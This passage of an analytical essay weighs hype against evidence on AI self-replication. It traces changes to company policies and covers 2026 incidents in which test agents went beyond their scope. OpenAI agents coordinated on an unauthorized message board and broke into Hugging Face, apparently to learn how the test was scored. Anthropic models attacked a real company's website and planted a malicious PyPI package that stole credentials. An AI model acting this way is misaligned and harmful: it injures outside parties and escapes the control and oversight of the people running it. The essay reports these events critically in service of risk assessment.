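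Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly strong evidence against Jacobin's argument as it applies to individuals. It doesn't show whether a newspaper or a parliament, with limited space or time, would drop one subject to make room for the other.

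### Did policy follow the hype?

If hype drove policy, companies should have tightened their rules on self-replication when the public was excited about it. They did nearly the opposite.

Concern about replication appeared in official documents well before AutoGPT. The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of researchers and industry leaders have endorsed since 2017, called for strict controls on systems that copy or improve themselves. The concern entered company policy in 2023, after METR's early tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes later developments.

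| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy makes autonomous replication a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covers it under "model autonomy", one of four tracked categories |
| October 2024 | Version 2 of Anthropic's policy turns the trigger into a "checkpoint" |
| April 2025 | Version 2 of OpenAI's framework moves it to a research category |
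| Early 2026 | Version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops it from the ASL-3 thresholds |

ASL-3 is a set of stricter measures, mainly against theft of the weights and dangerous misuse. Anthropic's first policy would have required ASL-3 for a model that showed enough skill at autonomous replication. Under the second policy, such a model would have prompted more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not have automatically required ASL-3. By then Anthropic had a separate threshold for models that could automate AI research.

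According to OpenAI's document, the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (not possible before), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Dangers that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five conditions go into research categories, which, unlike tracked categories, can't hold up a release. Replication is a research category, and OpenAI defines it to exclude harm that depends on skills it tracks elsewhere, such as hacking.

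There is a sensible case for these changes. Replication is catastrophic only if the copies can do a lot of damage. They would probably do it through hacking or automated research, which both companies still watch for. Anthropic had also been using ASL-3 for its strongest models since May 2025 because of the risk from biological weapons, so a replication trigger would have added little for those models. The company's risk report on Mythos Preview still covers replication.

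But the companies relaxed these rules at an uncomfortable time, when models were getting much better at both the RepliBench tasks and Palisade's test. Two of OpenAI's conditions look much easier to meet than they did in April 2025, since replication is now more plausible and several groups have measured it. The harm would also be hard to remedy if Zhou and Freeman are right that nobody could switch such a replicator off. It is still debatable whether the harm is severe and new enough, because ordinary worms have been spreading since 1988.

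None of these changes fits the idea that public excitement pushed the companies into overreacting. Anthropic was removing replication from its list in early 2026, just when Automaton and Moltbook were famous. The changes fit a little better with the idea that ridicule makes a risk easier to neglect, but there is no documentary evidence that ridicule was the reason for them. Five changes at two companies are too few to show much about causes.

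### What the laboratories' agents did in 2026

Governments seem to have responded much more to incidents than to claims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

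Anthropic then went back through more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes the three cases it found. In each, the model was supposed to find hidden information in an imaginary organisation's network:

- Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it found a real company's website with the same name and broke into that.
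- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company, where it took login details.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one. It later worked out that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

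Word choice also mattered. Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model had "autonomously" broken into two companies and that Anthropic's disclosure deepened fears of AI outpacing its safeguards. Axios corrected its story because Anthropic's models hadn't escaped from anything. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, had left the connection open. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online.

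These incidents are poor evidence that the models wanted to be free, which is what the word "escaped" suggests. The models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and Axios found no sign of independent goals. Calling the incidents just a configuration mistake understates them, because the open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a stranger's website but not why it attacked the site. None of the models copied its weights or funded itself, so the incidents don't support the larger claims in this field, but they do show that agents can harm outsiders without doing either.

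The official responses came quickly by the standards of government:

- The US Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an inquiry that summer, subpoenaed both companies and reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.
- California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.
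- The European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies for as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers think the research exemption in the EU's AI Act puts such tests beyond its reach, The Next Web (October 2026) found in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

All three concern actual events, with dates, victims and logs. A few weeks of real break-ins led to subpoenas, whereas years of argument over whether AI might one day spread by itself had led to voluntary policies that the companies could rewrite.

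The California case may also affect how companies talk about risk. If a court has to decide whether an attack was foreseeable, a company's published warnings are obvious evidence that it foresaw something of the kind. This legal exposure is a good reason to doubt that warnings are advertising without risk, but it could also persuade lawyers to keep future warnings private.

### The case against exaggeration

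People who object to hype are often defending the real warnings. An official who spends a week on a fake Moltbook screenshot has a week less for Palisade's results. Exaggeration also misdirects effort. A minister who believes that models are deciding to attack may ask for research into their motives, when the immediate problem is millions of devices with no password. If the tornado studies are a guide, repeated false alarms also lead to some deaths.

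A rough calculation shows how this could add up. All the figures are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious AI worm in the next few years, and that a quick response would prevent $25 million of damage. If exaggerated claims lower the chance of a quick response from 80% to 70%, their expected cost is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times \$25\text{ million} = \$125{,}000$$

That is a lot for some posts on X, though it is small compared with the damage itself. False alarms are harmful in this way only if the danger is real, so people who think it is imaginary can't use this argument.

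### The case against waiting

The argument for acting early starts from the premise that only a real outbreak could show conclusively that a model can spread outside the laboratory. Researchers can remove obstacles one at a time, as Zhou and Freeman did, but critics can always say that the remaining ones would have stopped the model in real life.

By then there may be little time. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become about 1,000 in a month. A government that took four weeks to agree on a response would face about 645 times as many infected devices as when it started. Real growth would slow as easy targets ran out, but a response takes the least effort in the early weeks.

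Protection can also take much longer than a month. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024, but the older television boxes are still plugged in. Anyone who waits for proof before setting such a rule will protect only devices sold several years later.

#### Matching the response to the evidence

The two cases conflict less than the people making them do, because they tend to have different actions in mind. Acting on a warning makes sense when

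$$p > \frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{\text{harm it would prevent}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the danger is real. Suppose again that a good response would prevent $25 million of damage. An internet provider that could get it by spending $200,000 on spotting large transfers between household gadgets should do so if $p$ is above 0.8%. A measure costing $10 million would need a probability of over 40%. The October experiments may well justify the first and not the second. (They would justify more if the possible harm were much greater, which is where most of the disagreement about AI lies.)

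Simplified tests are enough to justify cheap precautions, particularly those worth taking anyway, such as secure passwords, which also stop ordinary worms. Expensive or hard-to-reverse measures should wait for better evidence, which is a reason to fund the work of gathering it now.

### Reporting that helps both sides

Anyone reporting a claim of self-replication or self-improvement should state near the top who told the model to do it, what it copied or changed, and which obstacles people had removed. The report can do this without being dull. The headline "AI worm spreads through unlocked test devices, but small models still fail" is exactly as long as Euronews's and would have given Kurtzer much less to criticize. Companies should take the same care with their own titles and search summaries, because most people read those instead of the post.

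What AI agents can do now and how that is changing need separate sentences, as in the 2023 newsletter. Black and colleagues covered both in one sentence when they introduced RepliBench, writing that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but "succeed on many components and are improving rapidly". Because the sentence includes both points, readers can't fairly call it fear-mongering or quote it in full as an all-clear.

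Probabilities are more helpful than words like "soon" and "could". In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a forecasting program. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice. Volunteers who were also told the probability of frost followed it more often and made better decisions. If a predicted event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 20% chance loses less credibility than someone who said it would happen.

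Forecasts also need a set date for checking them. In January 2027 Anthropic could run its eight-device test on the best models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, to see whether they had caught up with GLM-5.2 on schedule, and publish the result either way. Wen could similarly choose a hundred automatons now and report all their balances in six months. Newspapers that carried the original warning should also report the outcome, even if it is dull.
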